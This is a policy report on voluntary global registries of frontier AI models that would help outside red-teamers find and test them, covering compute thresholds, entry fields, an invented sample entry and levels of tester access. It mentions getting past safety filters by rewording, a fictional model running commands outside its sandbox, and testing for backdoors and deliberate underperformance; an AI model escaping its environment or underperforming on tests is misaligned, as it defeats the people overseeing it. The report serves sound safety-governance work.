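# Voluntary global registries of frontier AI models for red-team testing: the case for and against

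## What the proposal is and where it came from

A voluntary global registry of frontier AI models would be a single international list where developers could choose to enter their most capable models, so that people outside the company could find them and test them for dangerous abilities and faults. No such registry appears to exist. The idea combines registration, which governments use to keep track of things such as companies, cars and pesticides, with red-team testing, which AI developers do in-house and sometimes invite outsiders to do.

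A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. *Red-team testing* means structured attempts to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities, in order to find faults before they do harm. A tester might try to persuade a model to explain how to culture a pathogen after it has refused, or have it attack a copy of a company's network to see how far it gets. An *external tester* is a person or body outside the developer that does this testing, such as a government institute, a company, a non-profit or an academic group.

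Suppose a university group wants to find out whether a new model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. The group must first learn that the model exists, which is hard before a public launch. It must then find someone at the company who can approve the test, and agree on which version it gets, whether the safeguards are on, and what it may publish. It must repeat this with each developer. The group could buy ordinary access instead. But as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), someone who tests a model through its public interface has trouble telling whether the company later changed the model, or even which model answered a given prompt.

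Governments also negotiate with companies one at a time. In June, Craig Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for a voluntary review that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) relayed reports that the institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, would not get access to the two companies' new models. The American government had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI. It had dropped that request by October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

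AISI presumably knew that the models were coming and whom to call, but it lacked permission, which a list of models does not provide. A registry would help the university group learn of a model and find the right contact. It would help with permission only if developers included an offer of access in their listings.

### What counts as a registry

In this report, a *registry* is a list of models, with specified information on each, that a named body maintains under stated rules. That body, the *registrar*, checks what developers submit and decides who may see which information. An *entry* is the registrar's record of one model.

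Registration is different from a licence, which is permission to release a model. A registrar who only records models cannot refuse one for being dangerous. But if a law forbids anyone to use an unregistered model, whoever can remove a model from the register can also take it off the market, which is most of what a licensing authority does.

A registry also differs from a model card, which is the developer's own description of a model, with contents the developer chooses. A registry entry might repeat much of a model card, but in a format common to all developers and with a registrar answerable for the list. Outsiders also compile databases of models from public announcements and papers. These are useful for research, but the developers listed have made no commitments. The databases will miss models that developers have not disclosed, and they do not give testers access to models.

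### The 2023 case for national registries

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, was the fullest early argument for registering frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the commentary in July 2023. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was then Carnegie's president, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.

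The proposal's proponents were responding to a lack of information. Policymakers knew only what companies chose to tell them about generative models, and each company could only guess at what its rivals were building. Nobody in government could say who was training a more powerful model or who would get to use it. The proponents thought a country should find out what there was to regulate before arguing about rules.

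The proposed scheme was entirely compulsory. Each country would set up its own registry for models above a threshold of size and capability, set near and slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would have to disclose the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of each such model, but would keep the model itself and its data files. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry. A developer that filed deceptive or inadequate information would face substantial penalties, including at least removal from the registry.

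The scheme's force came from making it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services. Customers would therefore ask for proof of registration, and a developer without it would have nobody to sell to. Hadfield and colleagues also expected the rule to help identify developers that needed closer scrutiny. Registering would take little effort, so firms that meant no harm would mostly comply, and the few that avoided it would stand out.

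Two features of the plan are hard to reconcile with the idea of a registry for testers. The disclosures were to be confidential to government, and the three writers contrasted this with the then-draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of models in a public database. The plan also required no testing. Hadfield repeated both points in 2026. As Hadfield now describes the proposal, a developer reports what tests it has run and what it knows of the model's risks, but need not run any particular test or meet any standard. The purpose is what Hadfield calls "legibility to the state", which builds on the political scientist James Scott's account of how governments came to map land and make surnames permanent so that they could tax people.

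The 2026 version is more explicit about the power a registry would give the government. Buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, perhaps at every call to the model, so suspending the registration would work as an "off-switch". If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that its rivals had not yet tested for, the government could quickly halt deployment. The 2023 article had already called registration a foundational step towards licensing in places where policymakers later wanted it, so developers have reason to suspect that a registry could lead to stricter regulation.

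The premise that policymakers know little about frontier models is somewhat out of date. In 2023 the three writers said that policymakers' knowledge depended "entirely" on what companies disclosed; in 2026 Hadfield says "largely". Governments now test some models themselves, but mostly because the developers agreed to it, so much of the original complaint still holds.

### From Venice to Geneva

The idea of registering AI models entered international discussion through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior AI scientists from China and the West. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked on nuclear arms control.

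The participants asked for registration at each of their first three meetings. In October 2023, IDAIS (2023) recommended "mandatory registration" under domestic law for making, selling or using models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies. In Beijing the following March, the group extended the recommendation to training runs, which would let a government learn of a model before its developer finished it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also proposes tying a country's access to world markets to whether its rules meet a global standard.

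The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced the version closest to a global scheme. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that each country's AI safety authority commit to model registration. An international body would bring those authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (danger signs agreed in advance). Countries would still keep their own registries and coordinate them, rather than share a single worldwide list. Joining would be voluntary for states, but developers in a state that joined would presumably have to register.

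The Venice participants also asked states to mandate regular tests for worrying capabilities and, before deployment, independent audits by third parties with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. But they listed registration under emergency preparedness and testing under safety assurance, and did not suggest that testers use a register to find models.

These statements are also less independent of the Carnegie article than they seem. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Hadfield among the experts in Venice. Hadfield also co-wrote the 2024 report by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, *AI Model Registries*, which sets out a national and compulsory design in more detail. Much of the written record therefore involves one scholar. Repeated endorsements from an overlapping group should count for less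 than the same number from unconnected people, though this is not an argument against the idea itself.

Registries and testing finally appear together in the record of a dialogue that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, held in Geneva on 10 July 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes "a strong emphasis on the need for registries of AI models", together with independent verification and stress-testing, especially for frontier systems. This single sentence is the closest thing the proposal has to a founding text. It does not specify which speakers favoured registries, who would run one, what it would contain or whether joining would be compulsory.

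The surrounding pages contain differing views on regulation. Brian Tse, who heads the consultancy Concordia AI, argued for compulsory rules, telling the meeting that China already requires developers to register generative models and put them through safety assessments before public release, and complaining that dumplings face more rules than AI does. A list of helpful standards in the same report includes registration and identification of AI-generated content, models and agents, but also a call to reduce the monitoring and reporting duties that burden developers. ITU's account of the discussion on computing power records proposals for licensing large training runs and, separately, for registries of high-risk systems, so at least some participants distinguished between the two. The text is a non-binding co-chairs' summary, offered as input to a later UN meeting.

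That UN meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026, was the first at which all UN members gathered specifically to discuss AI governance, according to the European Union's statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In September 2026, more than twenty leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They called for mandatory testing before release, outside evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and a look at whether to create an international institution, but they did not mention a registry.

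The official text closest to this proposal so far is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They agreed to create a public shared repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The developers also committed to disclose capabilities and known risks and, "where appropriate", to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators. The declaration is global in ambition, largely voluntary and concerned with red-teaming. Its repository would hold methods and findings, so testers could learn how others had examined a model, but they would have to look elsewhere to find out which models were open to testing and on what terms.

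Nobody appears to have published a design for exactly this scheme, so anyone judging it has to piece it together from separate sources. The list and much of what goes into an entry come from the Carnegie article, the international body from Venice, and the pairing of registries with stress-testing from Geneva. The voluntary element comes from company pledges and government programmes. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) recounts that, by late 2023, 15 AI companies had signed commitments at the White House that called for external red-teaming. More recently, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models, which CADE describes in *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. Both rely on developers agreeing to outside tests that no law requires, though neither is a registry.

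### From national and compulsory to global and voluntary

Combining these parts changes the 2023 proposal a great deal. Voluntary registration is registration that no law requires, though buyers, insurers or governments may reward it. Without the law, buyers have no duty to check whether a model is registered, and a registrar can't stop a developer from selling a model by removing it from the list. Registration also becomes a much weaker way to tell good developers from bad, because a firm that doesn't register is no longer breaking the law. It may have something to hide, but it may also be short of staff, already working privately with a government institute, or unwilling to trust the registrar.

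Secrecy is also harder to maintain in a global registry. A government that runs a national registry can promise that no other government will read the file, but at least part of each entry in a global registry for testers has to be visible to people in many countries, some of whom work for rival states.

Because the scheme is voluntary, it needs no statute or treaty to begin. A few willing developers and a registrar would be enough, and one entry could serve testers everywhere. A global registry could include a model from any country if its developer chose to enter it, whereas a national law applies to a foreign developer only if that developer wants to do business in the country.

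*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) compares China's and Britain's algorithm registers and concludes that oversight depends on mandatory registration, verification and consequences. China has made it illegal to deploy a system without a registration number. Britain formally requires central government bodies to register their algorithmic tools, but no outsider verifies the entries, and bodies that fail to register face no formal consequences.

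This counts somewhat against a voluntary registry. The British register is compulsory on paper and still gives little oversight, which suggests that checking the entries matters at least as much as requiring them. The Chinese entries hold little more than basic information, yet they revealed important features of the country's AI industry once the researchers put them together. A list meant to show testers which models exist needs to provide that kind of overview more than it needs penalties behind it. But the overview depends on the list's coverage, and in China that coverage came from a legal requirement to register.

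## Which models would be listed and what each entry would say

A compulsory registry needs an entry rule so that developers know when they have to register. A voluntary registry needs one too, even though developers could choose to enter small models, because without it nobody can tell whether a list of twelve models is nearly complete or missing half the frontier models it should include. The rule also keeps the list short enough for testers to work through.

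*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds a set value of some quantity. People who design such rules for frontier models care about danger, but they have to compromise between that and what they can measure. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because much of the testing has to happen before anyone knows what a model can do. They admitted that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation and suggested, as a first approximation, looking at models that advance the state of the art or whose training used a very large amount of computation.

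### Counting training compute

Lawmakers have mostly settled on training compute, though a vetoed Californian bill used a training cost of $100 million. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because it has to plan its use of hardware in advance. For large models of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb:

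training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The six comes from counting operations. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

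6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above the 10^25 training operations at which EU law presumes a model poses "systemic risk", and below the 10^26 in a 2023 American executive order, since rescinded. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of this size. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts it at 3.8 × 10^25.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. In this example, the true figure could be from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, still between the two thresholds. The model's design matters more. A "sparse" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If this model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

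A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Twenty thousand chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would take about 52 days to train the dense model. A registrar could check one calculation against the other, but both would use the developer's own numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

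When a developer publishes too little about a model's training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI infers it from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the group tried it on models with known compute. In mid-2025 its list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and it could not confidently rule out another 22. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a problem for a voluntary registry, because if only the developer knows whether a model passes the threshold, nobody else can say with confidence that the model is missing from it.

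Fixed thresholds also go out of date quickly. The compute behind the largest models doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, or grows tenfold in about 20 months. In April 2025 about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 and 81 by the end of 2028. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, according to estimates cited by McKernon and colleagues. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. A registry with a fixed threshold would therefore list many unremarkable large models and miss some dangerous small ones.

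### Measuring ability, or distance from the best model

A registry could instead list models by what they can do, which is much closer to what testers care about. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety frameworks of this kind, under which the company is supposed to add security and tighten its controls when a model reaches a defined level of ability. But the registry is supposed to help arrange testing, and someone would have to test a model first to find out whether it belongs on the list. For a new model, that first tester will usually be the developer. McKernon and colleagues wanted to use capability tests in their national registry but decided in 2024 that the available ones were not good enough, so they used size, compute and data instead until better tests arrived.

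The remaining option is to compare each model with the best one in existence. EU law uses this comparison as the test underlying its compute threshold. The legal category covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", a level the European Commission expects to rise over time. A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that safeguards make it harmless. A registry should also disregard safeguards when deciding which models to list, because checking whether they work is a large part of what testers do.

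*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also counts the models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It forecasts a steady median of 14 to 16 such models, with a range of 6 to 35. Testers could plausibly keep up with 15 models, but not with 165. A registry that used this definition would drop models as larger ones were trained, even though the older models would be no less dangerous than before. At the current pace, a record-setting model would drop out after about 20 months. The registry could avoid this by keeping models listed for as long as people can use them.

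Experts disagree on how much weight compute should carry. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford white paper, reports the views of 166 of the 379 people invited, a mix of members of the OECD's network of AI experts and other AI researchers. In autumn 2024, participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean score |
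|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| The limits of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should help to pick out models for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |
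| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The participants preferred capability thresholds but doubted that anyone can apply them well yet. The statement with the most support in the survey was about outside verification, which currently works poorly with either kind of threshold.

People from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for scrutiny (−0.17), while the other participants favoured it (0.79). The gap is a rough estimate because the private sector made up only about a fifth of the sample, but it matters because a voluntary registry depends on these people. Schuett and colleagues also warn that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so the results may overstate how desirable participants found thresholds.

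A mixed rule seems best. McKernon and colleagues proposed that a model should qualify if it reaches 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 training tokens, or 10^12 active parameters. They set a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data from areas such as biology, chemical weapons or hacking, or shown to make dangerous work in those areas easier. The 400-billion-parameter model above reaches none of the three general thresholds. They set those thresholds just above the models of the time, and the largest models have since passed them. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

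A voluntary registry could sensibly keep the rule that meeting any one criterion is enough, but replace the fixed numbers. The registrar would invite a developer to list a model if its training compute was within a factor of ten of the largest known run, or if it matched an already listed model on an agreed test of dangerous ability. This treats compute as a first filter, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also does. Listing a model unnecessarily does little harm when listing is voluntary, so the registrar can invite developers to list borderline models too.

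### Models that don't fit the rule neatly

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register models only before public release, because earlier information is less reliable and many experimental models are never released. They accept that a model could do harm before then, for instance if developers lost control of it during testing or someone stole it. Registration just before release is too late for a registry meant to arrange testing, because testers would have no time to influence the decision to release. The European Commission expects developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. A voluntary registry could ask for an entry once staff begin using a model for real work, and show it only to the registrar and selected testers. However, nobody outside the company would know if a developer failed to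 submit an entry.

Derivatives raise a different problem, because they can be very capable even when training them took little compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, this separates what a model can do from the original training run. The European counting rules exclude the compute used to train the larger model but include the compute used to generate private training data, even samples the developer discards. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model learns from 5 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model. Training it takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24. The total is about half the European threshold, yet the smaller model may have kept much of the larger one's ability.

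Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower material, usually costs far less than training the original model, and it can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. A model's entry should therefore name any model it was derived from. A derivative should get its own entry if it has different safeguards or is clearly better at something dangerous, whatever it cost to make.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, but a registry entry would still tell testers which exact files the developer released, what other people have found and whom to contact about a fault. The original developer would need only one entry per model, since it can't track every altered copy. Epoch AI likewise counts Llama 3.1 405B once and ignores its variants. The entry should also state plainly that a fix won't reach copies already downloaded. Some experts want separate thresholds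 for open models, though the private sector again disagreed with everyone else in Schuett and colleagues' survey (−0.42 against 0.52). A lower threshold may be sensible in a law, because developers can't recall an open model, but it matters less in a registry for testers, who already have the model.

Thresholds based on training compute ignore tools and working time, which can change what a model can do without changing the model. With a web browser, somewhere to run code and several hours to work, a model can finish tasks that it would fail in a short chat. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime addresses inference, the computation that a model uses while running. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways a developer can reach frontier ability with less training compute than the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models,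 expanding a model, or using far more compute at run time.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, but calls it imperfect. The score would be hard to use in a registry because a model's inference compute, and therefore its score, varies from user to user. A simpler approach is to list each model once and record the tools and time limits used for each test result. Readers could then see when a reassuring result came from a chat window, which is weak evidence about the same model working overnight as an agent.

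Frequent model updates are probably the most common difficulty. McKernon and colleagues would group versions into families and require a full new submission only when a version exceeds the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous ability. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name. It would also confirm or correct the whole entry twice a year. This limits paperwork, but if each version counts as the new baseline, a developer could make five updates of 15% each, doubling the compute without ever filing a full submission. Comparing each version with the last full submission would prevent this.

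A worse gap for testers is that an update can weaken a model's safeguards without making the model bigger. A finding about the March version may not hold for the April one. Each new version therefore needs at least a dated notice of what changed, and any change to the safeguards should count as major. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey would probably support this, since they favored checking models against thresholds whenever a new version comes out (1.30) as well as at regular intervals (1.41).

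### The information that governments want

Two designs from 2024 detail what developers should disclose. One is McKernon and colleagues' national registry. The other, from *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), is a reporting scheme that could be voluntary, in which developers send safety information to governments, one another and independent experts. Hadfield co-wrote this paper too.

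Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure," in which different groups receive different information. Only governments would learn how a developer builds and deploys its models. Governments, independent experts, and other developers that contribute information themselves would learn about risks and safeguards. The public would receive none of this information. McKernon and colleagues would give the public a searchable list of registered models and keep most other details confidential.

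For a registry that serves testers, the proposed fields sort roughly as follows.

| Information | Proposed by | Who needs it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and address; model and version names; release status | McKernon | Everyone | Low |
| Ownership, insurance, major customers (optional) | McKernon | Government | Medium |
| Licence; whether weights, data and code are public | McKernon | Everyone | Low |
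| Total and active parameters | McKernon | Government | Medium |
| Training compute | Both | Government | Medium |
| Amount and types of training data | Both | Government; testers in biology and hacking | Medium; high for exact sources |
| Architecture | Both | Government | High if detailed |
| Chips, cloud providers, data centres | Both, in different detail | Government | High, above all for locations |
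| Current and planned training runs | Kolt | Government | High |
| Intended uses and other known uses | Both | Everyone | Low |
| Test methods and results | Both | Testers and government; a summary for the public | High if they reveal a working attack |
| Incidents and near misses | Kolt | Testers, government, other developers | Medium to high |
| Safeguards against misuse | Kolt | Testers and government; a summary for the public | Medium |
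| Security around weights and code | Both | Government | High |
| Monitoring after release | Both | Government; testers in part | Medium |

The papers differ most over hardware. Kolt and colleagues include data centre locations among what developers could report to governments. McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting these locations, because a stolen list would help saboteurs and spies, and governments have lost sensitive files before. They would ask only for total computing capacity and the name of any cloud provider when collecting information about hardware. Their caution is right for an international registry, because testers have no use for a data centre's address and some governments would object to a foreign registrar holding it.

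McKernon and colleagues want developers to describe a model's architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell it from similar models, but not enough for a rival to copy it. They also ask developers for more precise figures than the European Commission does, to within 10% for compute and parameters and 5% for the number of training tokens. A government might want that precision for forecasting, but a 30% margin is enough for deciding whether a model belongs on a list of testing candidates.

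Governments' and testers' needs overlap most on test results. McKernon and colleagues would ask developers for details of the tests they had run: the methods, the scores, results for individual questions where possible, and successful attempts to get past safeguards. Kolt and colleagues add detail for biology, where a developer could report the size and skills of the red team, whether outside experts took part, what tools and fine-tuning the team used, and how much the model improved on methods that involve no AI. With those details, a tester can judge how thoroughly a developer tested a model before reporting that it found no dangerous ability.

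Some of the boundaries suit governments better than testers. Kolt and colleagues would let only governments see the full list of biology papers and datasets used in training. Independent experts would still learn what the developer chose to leave out. That is probably enough to plan a test, because it points them to gaps that a skilled user might fill by other means. They also propose removing developers' names from damaging reports sent to rivals and experts. A testing registry can't do this for findings about a listed model, because the next tester can make little use of a finding without the model's name and version.

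### The information that testers need

A complete government file would be of little help to a university group planning a test, because knowing the parameter count and the cloud provider would not help it get started. Five other pieces of information would be useful for that, but the two designs contain only parts of them.

The group needs a contact who can approve a test. McKernon and colleagues include telephone, email and emergency details, but these are for regulators, and whoever answers may have no authority over testing. The group also needs to know what levels of access the developer offers, from ordinary use up to versions without safeguards. If it needs a version without filters and the developer offers none, it can look elsewhere before spending weeks on an application.

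Test dates matter because testing is most valuable between the end of training and release, which may be only a few weeks apart. A specialist team needs to know in advance when a stable version will be ready. It also needs a list of that version's safeguards. When a model does not help with a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge or have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Removing the filter later would have very different effects in each case.

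Earlier findings save testers from repeating one another's work and show whether a developer fixed the reported faults. They are also the most dangerous part of the entry, because a description of an unfixed fault can serve as instructions for an attack. The registrar can publish a summary, give approved testers the details of repaired faults, and hold back methods that still work until a particular tester needs them. Even trustworthy testers may look in the same places as the last team if they have read its report, so the registrar might do well to let some groups begin without it.

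### A sample entry

The entry below is for Orrin 3, an invented model from an invented company, Fennmark AI. It has the 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens of the earlier calculation. The public part is open to anyone:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registry number | 2026-041; last revised 30 November 2026 |
| Developer | Fennmark AI, Rotterdam, the Netherlands |
| Model and version | Orrin 3, version 3.1 |
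| Status | On sale since 14 September 2026 |
| Uses | Answers questions, reads images, and writes and runs code; customers mostly use it for software work |
| Openness | Closed: weights, training data and code are private |
| Reason for listing | Matches two listed models on the registry's test of hacking ability |
| Related models | No parent; Orrin 3 Small, a distilled version, has its own entry |
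| Tools | Web browser; a closed environment for running code |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse dangerous requests; filters for biology and hacking; monitoring of accounts |
| External testing | Two tests since August 2026; one team found a serious way round the biology filter, and a retest after the repair found it nearly closed |
| New testers | Welcome; apply through the registrar |
| Reporting a fault | Fennmark safety desk; reply within three working days |
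| Registrar's checks | Confirmed the developer's identity, the version on sale and both test reports; could not independently confirm training compute |

Approved testers can also read this part:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contact | Head of external testing and a deputy, with direct telephone numbers; either can approve a test |
| Access levels | Ordinary use; use without filters; a version without refusal training, at Fennmark's office only |
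| Next test dates | 11 January to 5 February 2027, for version 3.2; planned release 1 March |
| Version under test | Build 3.2-0107; Fennmark will leave it unchanged during the test dates |
| Safeguards in place | Ordinary use: all; without filters: refusal training and monitoring; office version: monitoring only |
| Tools and limits | Browser and code environment; up to 12 hours for each task |
| Changes since 3.1 | 6% more training compute, mostly for long software tasks; new biology filter |
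| Earlier findings, hacking | August 2026, security company, version 3.0, no filters: the model broke into 3 of 10 practice networks without human help |
| Earlier findings, biology | October 2026, university group, version 3.1: rewording got past the filter in 14 of 200 attempts; after a repair, 1 of 200 |
| Gaps in testing | Languages other than English; several copies of the model working together |
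| Publication | Testers may publish 30 days after sending Fennmark their findings, without instructions for unfixed faults |

The registrar keeps the rest:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Size and data | 400 billion parameters, all active; 15 trillion tokens of text, code and images |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run and 0.3 × 10^25 for later training; the hardware and parameter methods agree to within 12% |
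| Architecture | Dense transformer, the usual design for language models; no external memory |
| Hardware | Peak capacity of 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second; one named cloud provider; no site addresses |
| Data left out | Categories of biology and weapons research that Fennmark removed before training |
| Security | Rules on who can reach the weights; encryption; report of the last outside audit |
| Full test reports | Complete methods and results, for release to named testers case by case |
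| Unfixed faults | One way round the hacking filter, reported 22 November 2026; repair due 18 December |
| Incidents and near misses | July 2026: during an internal test, the model ran commands outside its closed environment for 40 minutes; Fennmark found no effect on outside systems |
| Monitoring | Weekly count of blocked biology requests; if it doubles, Fennmark reviews the cause within 24 hours and tells the registrar |
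| Next model | Training should end in May 2027; expected compute 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Emergency contact | Two officers with authority to suspend the service at any hour |
| Next full confirmation | Due 31 May 2027 |

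## How a listed model would come to be tested

Several people have to agree on terms before an outsider can test a listed model. In the sample entry for Orrin 3, an invented model, the developer Fennmark offers outsiders version 3.2 for 20 working days, from 11 January to 5 February 2027, and plans to release it on 1 March. A university group that studies biological risk reads the entry in early December and wants to take part.

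### Getting in

Fennmark decides when to post the test dates, and the registrar sends them to the testers it has approved. Even if the testers get enough notice, the dates may slip. If training finishes two weeks late and Fennmark keeps its release date, either the testers lose half their test or Fennmark loses most of its time for repairs.

Someone must then choose the testers, and at present the developer usually does. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, OpenAI staff first work out who might do what harm with the model and which questions about it they can't yet answer, then recruit testers to match. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, hacking, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI also considers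 testers' languages, locations, ages and professions.

OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, though outsiders can widen the scope later. This is sensible, but if the staff don't suspect that a model can do something, they may not think to invite anyone who would check for it. Personal connections also seem to matter. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes, and that people without connections might never hear back. The evidence is informal and comes from the writers' own circle. Still, a registrar could help by letting groups propose tests that the developer hadn't thought of, and by recording who applied and how long the developer took to answer.

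Testers would then need vetting, because one with a version of Orrin 3 that never refuses could use it to plan an attack, and a careless one could leak what it found. Ahmad and colleagues also worry that early access gives testers a head start over rivals in research or business. Today each developer runs its own checks. OpenAI asks applicants to its biological-risk bounty programme for their affiliation and experience, and requires those it accepts to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also requires one for its model safety bounty. A registrar could vet each group once for all developers, but developers would probably want to keep a veto. National rules could also override the registrar's approval. For example, people living in countries under American sanctions can't take part in Anthropic's security bounty.

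The last step before testing is the access agreement, which settles what the group can access, for how long, who pays, and what the group may publish. Lawyers for Fennmark and the university both have to sign, and they could easily spend all of December on it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* recommends standard contracts and limits on unreasonable secrecy clauses. A standard contract may be the most useful thing a registrar could offer, because it would settle most of these questions before anyone applied.

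### What each level of access reveals

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of access, in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They sort access to the model itself by how much of its internals a tester can examine.

| Access | What the tester can do | What this can reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | Whether the safeguards hold up in ordinary use | Dangerous abilities come to light only after release |
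| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with filters off, refusal training removed or the model's written reasoning visible | Obvious dangerous abilities; whether the model can't do a task or merely refuses | A tester misuses the unguarded version |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each answer, see how filters respond, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | Rare behaviour; abilities hidden by refusal training | A tester works out the model's size or design |
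| White-box | Also read and change the model's internal states, and control how it trains | Backdoors and other hidden behaviour; deliberate underperformance in tests | Someone reconstructs or steals part of the model |

All three levels of access in Fennmark's entry are black-box. Comparing them would help the group tell whether the model lacks information or is refusing to give it, but the group couldn't inspect the model's internals.

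The difference matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 attempts. A group that sends the prompt 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). It would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With grey-box access, the group can write a dangerous answer itself, look up the probability the model assigns to each successive token, and multiply those probabilities. The result is the chance that the model would produce exactly that text. Other wordings would be just as harmful, so the chance of a dangerous answer is higher, but the group has a minimum that it could hardly have found by sampling.

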